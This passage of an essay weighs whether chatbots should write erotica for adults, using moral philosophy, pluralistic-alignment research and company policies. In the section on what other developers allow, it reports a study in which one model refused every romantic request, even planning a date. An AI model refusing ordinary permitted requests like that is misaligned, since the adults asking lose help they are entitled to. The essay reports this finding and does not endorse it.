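The first row assumes that the thirty care only about their own access. Some may also want other adults to be free to read, as Helen might. If each of the thirty values that at 2 points, the total for access rises to 150 and the ban loses. A veto is just as unstable, because it lets one person with a protected value overrule everyone else until somebody who believes adults must always be free to read claims a veto too.

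### Dworkin's case for leaving them out

The best-known argument for the second row comes from Ronald Dworkin's *Is There a Right to Pornography?* (1981). In 1979 a British government committee under the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed restricting most pornography without banning it, arguing that free expression helps a society develop in the long run. Dworkin thought this reason too weak, because hardly anyone believes that a community is better off with more pornography. He wanted an argument that would protect a person's private reading even if it made the community worse.

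Dworkin began with a form of utilitarianism, the view that a political decision is right if it satisfies people's preferences as fully as possible. He thought the view appeals to us because it treats people as equals, giving everyone's preferences the same weight regardless of who they are or how they like to live.

Suppose that many people adore a woman called Sarah and want her wishes to count double. If officials add this preference to the sum, Sarah gets much more than she otherwise would, almost as if the constitution had openly favoured her. A Nazi's wish that Jews should have less is a worse case of the same problem. Utilitarians hold that the Nazi is wrong about what people are owed, so they can't also hold that officials should work towards what he wants.

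Dworkin argued that moral disapproval of other people's sex lives corrupts the sum in the same way. The theory denies that one person's idea of good sex deserves less room than another's. If officials count the seventy people's belief that Helen's taste is degrading, they let that denied idea back in as a number. (By 1981 he was calling such preferences "political" or "moral" instead of "external".)

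He concluded that people have a right to moral independence. Nobody should lose a liberty just because officials or fellow citizens think her way of living is ignoble or wrong, even if they are correct. A government could still ban pornography if it turned out to cause violent crime, because that reason doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the people who read it.

H. L. A. Hart, whose defence of private liberty had helped Dworkin's side, disliked this argument. He pointed out that a minority's loss may imply only that the minority is too small, not that its members are inferior. Dworkin replied that this is true when the majority wants something for itself, such as safety. But if a ban wins only because of what the majority thinks of the minority's lives, the minority suffers because others find those lives disgusting. In the sum above, the ban has no points without the seventy people's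 disapproval.

Real objections are rarely only about what other adults do. Dworkin admitted that someone who wants sex to be a matter of respect and beauty, and wants to raise his children to see it that way, may find this harder if pornography takes hold in the culture, even if nobody displays it in public. Robert George, a Catholic legal philosopher, used that admission in Public Discourse (2011). He argued that, as with drugs, one person's use of pornography may do the public almost no damage, but an epidemic of such private acts does a great deal.

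A parent's wish about the culture his own family lives in is at least partly a personal preference, so it belongs in the second row. If wishes like that made up more than about 1.3 of each objector's 2 points, the seventy objectors would have over 90 points, and the ban would win again even with external preferences excluded.

Dworkin didn't think anyone could separate the two parts, because even the words people use for their own motives are too crude. As a compromise, he proposed that the law may act on mixed motives if it does no serious damage to the people it restricts. It may therefore confine pornography to certain districts, limit indecent advertisements and require warning labels. It may not forbid shops to send their goods in plain brown wrappers, because the only purpose of that rule would be to embarrass customers. By the same reasoning, a law could make Helen look for a switch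 in a menu, but could not make the company publish a list of everyone who had used it.

Dworkin's argument applies less to Ruth's objection than it seems to. He aimed it at people who think preferences should settle the matter, and he doubted that any familiar form of utilitarianism was the best theory. Ruth thinks writing the stories is wrong, and would think so even if no one else objected. She never asked anyone to weigh her discomfort.

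The right also holds only against governments. But Dworkin's worry still applies to a company that decides by survey what its chatbot may write, since Helen could then lose her story solely because other customers disapprove of her taste.

### Harsanyi's narrower filter

Unlike Dworkin, the economist John Harsanyi was a utilitarian, and he proposed excluding fewer preferences. He argued in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977) that the sum of people's preferences should leave out clearly antisocial ones, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarianism is based on goodwill towards everyone, so it can't require us to help one person hurt another. A spiteful person remains a member of the moral community, but their spiteful preferences don't count.

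Someone who objects to erotica because he likes spoiling other people's fun would fail this test. Ruth would pass, since she wishes Helen no harm and may even believe that Helen is better off without the story. If all seventy objectors are like Ruth, Harsanyi's test excludes none of them and the ban still wins by 140 to 90.

Harsanyi proposed a second filter in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992). He argued that in ethics we should count the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts and made full use of them. Some of the seventy may believe that an adult-content mode exists to undress women in photographs, and may stop minding once they learn that Helen wants a love story. If 26 of them changed their minds, the others would have only 88 points, and access would win.

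Harsanyi also thought that morality should leave people some freedom to choose. He found it absurd that a strict utilitarian who wants to read a book for entertainment has to ask whether she should be looking after the poor instead. He assigned this freedom a value, V, and held that a person may choose the less useful of two acts if its value plus V at least equals the value of the better one. In our sum, access falls 50 points short of the ban, so it would be permissible if freedom from such rules were worth 50 points to the hundred people together, or half a point each. This stretches his argument, because he was discussing what morality demands of one person choosing among her own acts, and Ruth would say that the question here is about the company's act.

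In a reply to Harsanyi, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng divides the objectors differently. He would count their feelings but ignore any concern for other people that doesn't affect how they themselves feel. On his test, the ban wins only if more than 45 of the seventy are actually upset, by 2 points each. This favours people who upset easily, because it gives no weight to an objector who has thought about the matter for years but isn't distressed by it.

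### Langton turns Dworkin's theory round

Rae Langton accepted Dworkin's principles in *Whose Right?* (1990) and argued that they could support restricting pornography. She started from his example of a white law student who wants only white classmates. The student's preference is about his own life, but he has it because he looks down on black people. Dworkin had concluded that a preference that depends on contempt in this way shouldn't count in favour of segregation.

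Langton argued that men's enjoyment of pornography that presents women as inferior may also depend on a view about what women are worth, even though it takes the form of a personal preference. If so, a Dworkinian should not count that preference. If permitting the material helps keep women in a lower position, women can also invoke a right to equal concern against permitting it, and that right would override the readers' preferences however many readers there were.

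Rae Langton also argued for this conclusion by analogy with university admissions. Dworkin defended admissions policies that favoured black applicants, although some white applicants lost by them, because the policies aimed at a more equal society and didn't treat anyone as worth less. Langton argued that a government might restrict some pornography for the same reason, without taking a view on whether it is decent.

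Both arguments depend on what pornography does to women, and Langton presented them that way. They also work only against certain material. If ten of our thirty readers like stories for portraying women as contemptible, their 30 points no longer count. Helen's 3 points still count, because the lovers she reads about treat each other as equals. The seventy people's 140 points remain excluded, because Langton didn't dispute that moral disapproval should carry no weight. Langton's reply gives women who are worse off a stronger claim than Dworkin had noticed, but it doesn't help Ruth.

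### The prude and the lewd reader

Dworkin's argument concerns adding up people's preferences, but a result by the economist Amartya Sen suggests that preferences about other people cause problems even when nobody adds them up.

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined two men, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than expose Lewd to it. Lewd would enjoy reading it, but would enjoy making Prude read it even more.

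| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | Nobody reads |

Sen then applied two principles that look harmless. The first gives each man the final say over his own reading. The second, which economists call the Pareto principle, is that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it.

1. "Nobody reads" and "Prude reads" differ only in what Prude does, so Prude decides. He prefers that nobody reads.
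2. "Lewd reads" and "nobody reads" differ only in what Lewd does, so Lewd decides. He prefers to read.
3. Both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so by unanimity it is better.

Together, these make "Prude reads" better than "Lewd reads", which is better than "nobody reads", which is better than "Prude reads". The ranking is circular, so whichever outcome we choose, another is better by one of the two principles.

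Amsterdam course slides, also titled *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (2009), prove the result for any rule that lets just two people each decide between one pair of options, provided the rule must work for any rankings people might have. Suppose there are four options, and the first person decides between x and y while the second decides between z and w. The first ranks the options w, x, y, z from best to worst, and the second ranks them y, z, w, x. The first person's right puts x above y, and the second's puts z above w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x. So x beats y, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x.

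The conflict may remain even if people describe the options in their own way, with Helen calling the event reading a story and Ruth calling it a company manufacturing smut. Mapping Ignorance, a science blog, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended Sen's theorem to people who see the same events differently.

### If Helen cares only about her own reading

Step 3 requires Lewd and Prude each to care more about what the other reads than about what he reads himself. These preferences are odd, Lewd's slightly more so than Prude's. Lewd would give up a book he likes in order to inflict it on Prude, who hates it, and Prude would read it to keep it from Lewd.

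Suppose Helen replaces Lewd and Ruth replaces Prude. Helen's first choice is to read the story, and if she can't, she doesn't mind whether Ruth reads it. Ruth has the same ranking as Prude. Ruth's right still puts "nobody reads" above "Ruth reads", and Helen's right still puts "Helen reads" above "nobody reads". But the third step fails, because Ruth would rather read the story herself than let Helen read it, and Helen prefers the reverse. They don't both prefer any one outcome to another, so unanimity doesn't affect the ranking. The ranking therefore has no cycle, and "Helen reads" comes first.

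Replacing Prude instead of Lewd has the same effect. Omar cares only about what he himself reads, so he would never take the book just to keep it from Lewd.

Even Prude's ranking fits Ruth poorly, because she objects to the company writing the story, and the company has written it whether she or Helen reads it.

An adult-content mode therefore doesn't usually raise Sen's paradox, because most people who want the mode have no wish to make Ruth use it. Without the cycle, there is still an older and simpler conflict between Helen's right over her own reading and the total of everyone's preferences, 140 against 90. Logic alone can't resolve this conflict. One has to decide whether the right limits what the total may be used for, as Dworkin thought it did.

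However, this way out of the cycle relies on Helen's good manners. Philip Pettit, a political philosopher in the republican tradition, holds that a person is free only if she is secure against interference, not merely lucky that nobody cares to interfere. By that standard, Helen's freedom has to survive the arrival of neighbours like Lewd. Christian List's *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* (2004) argues that this kind of freedom also faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that a republican can't easily escape it by assuming that people will have convenient preferences.

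### Giving up a right

Allan Gibbard, an American philosopher, kept both of Sen's principles but changed what it means to have a right. In *A Pareto-Consistent Libertarian Claim* (1974), he proposed that people can waive their rights and will want to when exercising a right would leave them worse off.

His example was a love triangle. Angelina wants to marry Edwin but would settle for a judge who is willing to marry her. Edwin wants to stay single but would rather marry Angelina than see her marry the judge. If Edwin stays single, Angelina marries the judge, which Edwin likes least. So he gives up his right to refuse her, and they marry.

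Prude is in Edwin's position. If Prude uses his right not to read the book, Lewd will use his own right to read it, which Prude likes less than reading it himself. So under Gibbard's rule, Prude waives his right. Lewd has no reason to waive his, because he can't do worse by keeping it. This breaks the cycle, and Prude reads the book.

Some readers see nothing wrong with that outcome. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a version of the story in which the two men agree that Prude alone will read. If both prefer this deal, it is hard to call it illiberal, but someone would have to enforce it, since Prude might turn the pages without reading. A state or a neighbour who checked that he was reading would be more intrusive than the censorship the example began with.

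A person may also decline to use her power over someone else even when she would like the result. Sen used this idea in 1976 to propose a different way out. He suggested that people with liberal values can have preferences about others' private lives without wanting anyone to act on them, and that a unanimous preference should be binding only when the people who hold it want it to count. Prude could say that he hates the thought of Lewd reading that book but that it is none of his business. Ruth can't say this, because she thinks it is her business.

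Under Gibbard's rule, Helen has no reason to waive her right, because nothing bad happens to her if she uses it. The objectors would have to offer her a reason. With our invented numbers they could afford to, if a point were worth the same amount of money to everybody. Seventy objectors could pay the thirty readers a total of 100 points to give up access. Each objector would pay about 1.4 points to avoid a loss of 2, and each reader would receive about 3.3 points for something worth 3. Everyone would gain without anyone overriding Helen's right.

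In practice, such a deal would fail. Each objector would hope that the other sixty-nine would pay. People with no interest in erotica would claim to want it to collect the money, and more people turn 18 every day. Ruth might not join in anyway. If her objection rests on a protected value, paying someone to refrain from a wrong may seem disgraceful to her, much as an abolitionist might hesitate to buy slaves to free them.

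### Distress at the mere knowledge

Perhaps the seventy have a complaint that doesn't depend on adding up preferences. They suffer when they think about what Helen is reading, and a liberal who wants to prevent suffering might have to care about that.

The Williams committee, which Dworkin quotes on this point, rejected the idea that being upset by the thought of other people's acts is a ground for coercing them. It reasoned that accepting this ground would mean "denying any substantive individual liberty at all". Hart had reached much the same conclusion two decades earlier.

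Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, looked for a more exact answer in *Offense to Others* (1985). He thought the criminal law may sometimes protect people from being offended, and asked readers to imagine riding a bus while other passengers do one revolting thing after another. In his view, how much protection the riders deserve depends on how bad the experience is, how easily they could avoid it, and whether they accepted the risk, weighed against how much the conduct matters to the people doing it. By those standards, someone who comes across Grok's sexual pictures while scrolling through X has a fair complaint, but someone who objects to an adult mode they have left switched off has hardly any.

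Ruth's distress comes from knowing that the stories exist, so she can't avoid it by looking away. It may go deeper than a bus passenger's disgust. Feinberg took such distress seriously but denied that it gives Ruth a grievance of her own. The stories upset her because she already believes they are wrong. Legally punishing someone for her sake would be punishing immorality under the guise of protecting her.

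He made an exception for people with a personal stake, such as a widow who learns that someone has mistreated her husband's body. This exception helps sort the cases in the Grok scandal. A woman may never see the picture a stranger made from her photograph, and may suffer only from knowing that it exists. Her distress resembles Ruth's in that respect, but the picture is of her, which gives her a personal complaint that Ruth doesn't have about Helen's invented lovers.

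In *Mill and the Value of Moral Distress* (1987), Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, argued that anyone who shares Mill's outlook should welcome moral distress. He went further than most liberals, who concede that it is bad and then look for reasons to ignore it. Mill wanted people with opposed ideas of the good life to confront each other, because beliefs lose their force when nobody challenges them. People who feel that their convictions are under attack will be disturbed, so if nobody were disturbed, the confrontation Mill hoped for would not be happening.

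On that view, the seventy people's distress is a symptom of healthy debate and should count as a gain, not a loss of 140 points. The argument suits OpenAI's announcement better than Helen's private reading. The announcement started a public quarrel about what a chatbot should be for, and Ruth may have come out of it with a clearer idea of what she believes. Helen's reading doesn't challenge anyone, because it gives Ruth no argument to answer.

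Waldron's point is also about the value of distress, and it doesn't settle whether the distressed person is right. Mill wanted confrontation because it might show people the truth. If the debate showed that Ruth was right, it would be strange to reply that her distress had been good for the debate and then carry on as before.

### Slavery and cruelty

The second row of the table, which counts only personal preferences, has a serious defect. It would also ignore people who opposed slavery.

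In a hypothetical town of a hundred people, ten are slaves. Each slave loses 8 points from slavery, or 80 in all, and each of the other ninety people gains 1 point from cheaper goods. Sixty of those ninety still think slavery is wrong, and each gives ending it a weight of 2 points, or 120 in all. If every preference counts, the total is 200 points against slavery and 90 for it, but if only personal preferences count, it is 80 against and 90 for, and slavery continues.

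It can't be right to count only people's preferences about their own lives, because that would have meant ignoring abolitionists who were free themselves and leaving slavery in place. We would also have to ignore people who campaign against dog fighting without owning a dog, or against child labour in a country they have never visited. The same rule would exclude Ruth, but that doesn't show that her preference shouldn't count.

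Letting the abolitionists' 120 points back in would make slavery lose, but for the wrong reason. Slavery would be just as wrong in a town where none of the ninety minded it, yet there it would win by 90 to 80 even with every preference counted.

Dworkin's reply to another of Hart's objections suggests a better repair. Hart had asked whether it violated anyone's rights to count the support of heterosexual liberals, who had no personal stake, for the 1967 English reform that legalised private homosexual acts between men. Dworkin answered that citizens may vote for what they think is just, but he opposed treating the fact that people hold a conviction as part of the case for it. The liberals argued that the old law was unjust, and their argument would have been as good even if hardly any heterosexuals had agreed with it.

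The abolitionists argued that slaves had a claim to their freedom, and didn't offer their own unhappiness as the reason to free them. So a defender of Helen can ignore the 120 points and still listen to the sixty people, because they are pointing to somebody else who has a claim of her own.

The second row is not enough to support this reply. The total already included the slaves' personal preferences, and they were outweighed. To get the right answer, the defender has to say that a person's claim to freedom is not an 8-point preference that ninety neighbours can outweigh with one point each. That requires a theory of rights as well as a rule about which preferences to leave out. Dworkin would agree, since he thought of rights as trumps over such totals.

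Cruelty to animals shows another gap. In a dogfight, a sum of people's personal preferences includes the spectators' pleasure but leaves out the dog, so nothing is weighed against that pleasure. The people who object are speaking on the dog's behalf. Again, the remedy is to count the dog's suffering, which doesn't depend on how many people object.

By this standard Ruth should get a hearing too. Her conviction adds nothing to the sum, but she is offering a reason, which deserves an answer. Defenders of the adult mode answer by asking her who the victim is. The abolitionist can point to the slave and the animal campaigner to the dog, but Ruth can't point to anyone if the lovers are invented and Helen asked for the story.

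### When people disagree about whether there is a victim

People have often disagreed about who counts as a victim, so a majority that sees no victim may be overlooking one. Many slaveholders denied that the people they owned had any claim to freedom, and some philosophers once thought that animals were machines and felt nothing.

Abortion is the clearest modern example. Both sides agree that it is wrong to kill a person, but they disagree about whether a foetus is one. A defender of abortion who tells opponents to mind their own business has assumed that they are mistaken, because if they were right, there would be a victim and it would be everybody's business. She may have good arguments for her view of the foetus, but she has to give them, because a rule about external preferences can't settle whether a foetus is a person.

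Some objectors to AI erotica also name victims whom its defenders don't recognise. MacKinnon would name women as a group. George would name the community, because he thinks pornography damages the life its members share. Someone who believed that a chatbot could suffer might name the chatbot that has to play Ani. These claims need different answers. Research could in principle show whether women are worse off where erotica is common, though it would be hard to tell whether erotica was the cause. Surveying users couldn't show whether a language model has feelings.

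If it is disputed whether the stories harm anyone, we could weight the possible harm by its probability, which is sensible for a drug with uncertain side effects. A one in a hundred chance that the stories do somebody 1,000 points of harm would count as 10 points against them. But the objector has to give some reason for the one in a hundred, because otherwise anyone could win any argument by naming a large enough harm. It isn't enough to say that the harm can't be ruled out, since nobody can rule out that banning the stories would do somebody 1,000 points of harm too.

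It also helps to ask how the supposed victim is worse off, and to answer without calling the act immoral. A slave can't leave and may see her children sold. A mistreated dog is in pain. MacKinnon's claim passes this test, because violence against women and lower wages are bad for women whatever anyone thinks of pornography. Someone who says only that erotica degrades its reader still has to explain what "degrades" means. If it means that she becomes lonelier or less able to love her husband, that could happen to Helen, and researchers could look for it. But if it means that she is enjoying something she shouldn't, it restates the moral judgement without identifying a victim.

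Ruth can accept all this and still object, because she never said there was a victim. She thinks some things are wrong to make even if they leave nobody worse off, and the demand for a victim assumes that there are no such wrongs. Feinberg, who defended liberal limits on the criminal law over four volumes, didn't assume it. In the last of them, *Harmless Wrongdoing* (1988), he accepted that there may be "free-floating" evils, which wrong no one, and argued that they almost never justify sending anybody to prison. That is a reason not to prosecute Helen, but it doesn't settle what a company should write.

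A company that defends adult content by arguing that it has no victim would also have to reconcile that argument with its other rules. OpenAI, for example, bans sexual stories about children even when the children, like Helen's lovers, are fictional.

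## What can a setting for each user resolve, and who decides the rest?

Helen needs only a setting in her own account, whereas Ruth wants a rule for everybody. Research on pluralistic alignment, which aims to build AI systems that serve people with different values, can help a company satisfy Helen and Omar, and help a chatbot describe Ruth's view fairly. But it can't give Ruth that rule without taking away Helen's setting.

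### Three ways to serve people who disagree

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three forms of pluralism:

- An Overton pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if many people would agree with it.
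- A steerable model answers faithfully from a chosen viewpoint, such as that of a culture or a political school.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a particular population would.

All three kinds of model can handle a question of opinion, such as whether chatbots should write erotica for adults. An Overton model would set out both Helen's case and Ruth's. A steerable model could argue like a Catholic bishop if a user asked it to. A distributional model would answer no about as often as the public does, if asked many times for a one-word answer.

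But Helen wants a story rather than an opinion. An Overton model could offer her an explicit version, a mild version and a paragraph on why some people would write neither, but that would still require writing the explicit version. A distributional model would be worse. In the earlier example, where thirty of a hundred people want access, it would write the story about three times in ten. Helen would have to keep asking, and Ruth would object whenever she succeeded. Sorensen and colleagues don't recommend this. They suggest distributional models for tasks such as simulating a population or testing a survey, and accept that randomness is undesirable when a model's behaviour needs tight control.

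Later methods don't remove the difficulty. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present a range of views, whereas an earlier system, Modular Pluralism, needed a main model, several models for particular communities, and another to summarise their answers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains several scoring rules that together reflect how people divided when choosing between two answers. It also advises that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested matters. That may be good advice when a user asks which party to vote for, but refusing Helen's request for a story isn't neutral, because a refusal is what Ruth wants.

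In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works available by October 2026. Only 29 both pursued one of the three forms and measured success against an identified group of people. Most of those 29 dealt with steering or with matching a distribution, and only four dealt with presenting a range of views.

Wu and Bodhwani also show that a model can correctly predict a population's overall opinion while misjudging the groups within it. Suppose 80 per cent of one group approve of something and 20 per cent of another group of the same size do. A model that swaps the two figures will still correctly predict 50 per cent approval overall. A company that used a model to estimate public disapproval of erotica might get the national figure right but badly misjudge both evangelicals and atheists.

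They treat personalisation separately, because predicting what one user wants doesn't show that a system represents disagreement among many people. An adult-content switch is a simple form of personalisation. Ruth and Omar both have the switch off, so the company can't tell from their settings that one of them objects to such content being produced at all.

### Steering and its limits

A setting for each user works well when people want opposite things for themselves. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* found that some Character.AI users were annoyed or distressed when characters turned a conversation sexual, and one posted an example of coercive behaviour with a warning to other readers. Far more users were frustrated because the characters weren't sexual enough. A reliable setting could satisfy both groups, which no single rule could do.

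Ruth could also use the setting to make her own chatbot refuse every love scene and even argue for her view. But she objects to what happens in Helen's conversation, and to prevent that she would have to control Helen's settings too.

Someone also has to decide what the settings may cover. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that developers may want to rule out some options, such as hate speech. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, divide the decisions into three tiers:

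1. The model's maker must block content that is very likely to be illegal, including written sexual material about children.
2. The organisations that release, control or host the model may add their own restrictions and requirements.
3. Users choose among whatever is left.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. Helen's story is legal in many countries, so it usually passes the first tier. The company then decides at the second tier whether she gets a choice. Kirk and colleagues leave open what principles should guide that decision.

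A later version, *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), lists business ethics, community norms, strategic priorities and profit as possible grounds for limits. It also sketches how philosophers might set them. Mill could allow any personal choice that harms nobody else, whereas Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas might require the choice to serve the common good. Ruth would probably prefer the second approach, but choosing between the two settles much of her dispute with Helen.

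*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes starting from a floor of non-negotiable commitments, and accepts that this would rule out "a vast array of actual human preferences". Such a floor could in principle exclude erotica, and Helen and Ruth would then argue about which commitments belong in it.

Any rule for the whole platform therefore takes a side. A company that permits the mode treats the story as Helen's business, while one that bans it does what Ruth thinks it should, even if it is only worried about bad publicity. The chatbot can still discuss the matter neutrally, but under a ban Helen doesn't get her story. OpenAI's Model Spec, as reproduced in *SpecEval* (2025), states that a ban on content "does not imply support for the prohibition itself".

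Permission is the less intrusive side to take, though it doesn't answer Ruth's complaint. Ruth can still live by her convictions, since she needn't read the stories, pay for them or work on them, whereas a ban would stop Helen from acting on hers with that chatbot.

### Different rules for different users

A company that lets users choose must get its system to follow different rules for different people. It could write each user's rules into the system instructions, but long instructions make every request more expensive. It could also train a separate model for each combination of rules, but ten on-or-off rules would require 1,024 models.

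Researchers have looked for ways to adapt a model with fewer resources. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) describes Group Preference Optimization, which adapts a model to a group's preferences using a few examples. In *Compliance2LoRA*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) use an additional network that takes the policies in force as input and generates a small set of weights to add to the main model. The company can switch off a policy for a particular user by leaving it out of that input.

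Pathmanathan and Huang tested this on two small models. With every policy on, an automated checker rated 97.6 per cent of the larger model's answers safe, compared with 80 per cent for the original model and 93.6 per cent when the policies were in the prompt. Their method used about 577 tokens (fragments of words) per request, while putting the policies in the prompt used more than 2,000.

Switching off the policy on sexual content worked less well. On one of the two test sets, the model mentioned the policy less in its reasoning but still gave safe answers. The researchers attribute similar results for violence to the original model's training, which had already taught it to refuse. OpenAI's engineers had a related problem because removing a ban doesn't teach a model to write a good love scene. The experiment used harmful requests, so it doesn't show how the method would handle Helen's story.

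Filters have to adapt to each user's rules too. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether image filters change their decisions when the policy changes. A picture of a naked body, for example, might be acceptable in medical teaching but not in a family product. The benchmark contains 2,000 tests on 265 images, and almost every image is allowed under some policies and blocked under others.

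Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 50.6 out of 100 for handling such changes correctly, the best result among the existing models. GPT-5.4 scored 45.5, and Llama Guard 4, a specialised filter, scored 1.6. The researchers' own filter scored 72.1, but its ordinary accuracy on policies unlike those in its training was about 70 per cent, below Gemini's 78 per cent.

Song and colleagues write that acceptability is "not a property of the image alone" but also depends on the policy in force. This describes a filter's job well, but Ruth would reject it as a moral claim because she thinks making the content is wrong whatever the policy.

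Models make more mistakes when rules have exceptions. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy and asked which rules the conversation broke. The best model, GPT-5.5, found the exact set in 54.0 per cent of cases when each rule stood alone, 35.3 per cent when the policy contained exceptions and conditions, and 12.9 per cent when the policy also used invented concepts.

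This test is demanding, since a model can miss one broken rule and still block the right conversation. Newer models may also do better. But an adult mode needs this kind of policy, one that allows adults explicit scenes unless the story involves a real person or a child. A company that bans all explicit scenes has fewer exceptions to get wrong.

### What other developers allow

Adults who want erotica already get different treatment from different companies. Lai (2025), in *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?*, sent 20 romantic or sexual requests to each of four models in April and May 2025, ranging from a sunset date to graphic sex:

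- Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused them all, including a request to plan a romantic date.
- GPT-4o joined in with gentle romance and steered more explicit requests towards something milder.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted suggestive requests but refused the five most graphic ones.
- DeepSeek-V3 was inconsistent, and sometimes promised to keep things respectful before describing foreplay.

Lai scored the replies from 0, for a complete refusal, to 4, for direct or strongly implied sexual activity. For one mildly suggestive request, Claude's reply scored 0, GPT-4o's scored 1 and each of the others scored 4. Some scores are hard to follow. For example, Lai quotes one DeepSeek reply as an example of explicit engagement but gives it a 1, the score for a polite refusal. Still, the differences between models are too large to come only from the scoring. All four companies have since released newer models.

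Lai wants common standards, partly because romance writers and sex educators can't predict what a model will do. Clearer rules would help them. But a common rule on erotica would settle the dispute between Helen and Ruth for the whole industry, whereas now each can choose a company whose rules she prefers.

The companies' written rules also differ. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its apps, businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' customers. An early Anthropic policy banned pornographic content, and the September 2025 version also banned erotic chats and depictions of sex acts. Under that version, a company couldn't use Claude to run a romance app that wrote sex scenes.

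Google's December 2024 policy prohibits sexually explicit content made for pornography or sexual gratification, but allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. Like the Catholic bishops, Google distinguishes a scene that serves a work of art from one meant to arouse.

Meta took a looser approach with Llama 4, which it released in 2025 for others to download and build on. Its rules for the model forbid sexual violence and solicitation, and require developers to do any legally required age checks before supplying obscene material. They don't forbid explicit fiction about adults, so somebody else could use the model to build what Helen wants. Microsoft has refused to provide erotica at all.

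### What each compromise gives Ruth

| Compromise | What Ruth gains | What she can still object to |
|---|---|---|
| Off by default | She doesn't come across the content | The company writes it for any adult who asks |
| Text only | There are no sexual pictures or videos | The stories |
| Separate product or brand | The chatbot she uses stays free of it | The same owner makes it and profits |
| Regional rules | A ban where enough people agree with her | The company writes it elsewhere |
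| Right for staff to decline | Nobody has to work on it against their conscience | Willing colleagues do the work |
| Specialist providers | The best-known companies stay out | Somebody else makes it |
| Public vote or panel | A hearing, and a chance of winning | The content, if she loses |

A separate brand helps most if Ruth doesn't want to support the business. A new logo alone would do little for her, because her subscription might still pay to train the model behind both products. She would have more reason to be satisfied if a separate company ran the erotic service with its own model and accounts.

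Regional rules suit people who care mainly about their own community, but they do little for anyone in a local minority. Someone like Helen would lose her story if she lived in a conservative country, and the rules of a liberal country would do nothing for someone like Ruth. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a country's dominant norm can hide substantial disagreement among its people.

A right to decline the work can fully satisfy an employee whose protected value concerns only what she does herself. Medicine offers a precedent in Britain's Abortion Act 1967, which lets people with a conscientious objection refuse to take part in an abortion, except in an emergency. In 2014 the UK Supreme Court held that this right covered hands-on tasks but not the supervision of other staff, so two senior midwives lost their case. An AI company would similarly have to decide which work counts as taking part. Someone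 who writes erotic training examples is clearly taking part, but an engineer who keeps the servers running for every product probably isn't.

Leaving erotica to specialist companies would satisfy Ruth more than a setting for each user does, especially if she worries that famous companies make it seem ordinary. Helen would lose little if a specialist's product could write her story as well as ChatGPT can. But some specialists sell emotional attachment in addition to stories, and their customers can suffer when the product changes.

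*Me and My Bot* (2026) reports that the companion app Replika removed its erotic features, then reversed the decision after many users experienced the change as a loss. It also found that sexual roleplay was the main subject of fewer than 8 per cent of the Reddit posts it studied about relationships with companions. Companionship and romance were each about six times as common. Forum rules and embarrassment may have lowered the figure for sexual roleplay, so it doesn't measure how people use the apps in private.

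A vote or panel whose result bound the company would go further than OpenAI's exercise with about 1,000 participants. Someone would first have to decide who may take part, since ChatGPT has users in countries with very different sexual norms. A simple vote would also raise Dworkin's worry about bans that rest on disapproval. A panel that heard arguments and explained its decision would do better. If Ruth lost, she would have had a fair hearing, but the result wouldn't show that she was wrong.

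### Pressure through other companies

Objectors who can't persuade an AI company may be able to persuade a business it depends on. Kirk and colleagues (2023) compare their tiers to media scholar Tarleton Gillespie's "stacked moderation", in which app stores and hosting companies can restrict the platforms that rely on them. Investors and governments have similar power. OpenAI's investors questioned its adult mode before the company shelved it, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

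Apple's App Store rules have long banned pornographic material, including explicit descriptions meant to arouse. They allow occasional adult content from a web service if the app hides it by default and users turn it on through the service's website. Apple wrote this exception for material that users post, so it may not cover a story that a chatbot writes. Enforcement also seems uneven, since xAI offered Ani in Grok's iPhone app.

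A dispute over computer games shows how payment companies can become involved. In July 2025, the Australian campaign group Collective Shout published an open letter asking the heads of Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies to stop processing payments for shops that sold games depicting rape, incest or child sexual abuse. The group said it turned to them because Steam, the largest shop for computer games, had ignored its complaints for months. The games' characters were invented, but the group argued that such games encouraged violence against women, an objection much like MacKinnon's.

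Within days, Steam's owner, Valve, had removed many games and introduced a rule against content that might breach the standards of its payment processors, card networks or banks. Itch.io, a smaller shop popular with independent developers, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including games nobody had objected to. Its founder said he had to act quickly so that the shop could keep taking payments. Itch.io later relisted the free games and looked for payment companies that would handle the paid ones.

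The companies then disagreed about who was responsible. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that Mastercard had communicated with the payment processors, which had cited a Mastercard rule about damage to Mastercard's brand. The rule covers patently offensive material that lacks serious artistic value. It resembles the American legal test for obscenity, but a company applies it without a judge or jury. Angry players copied the campaigners' method and flooded the card networks with complaints.

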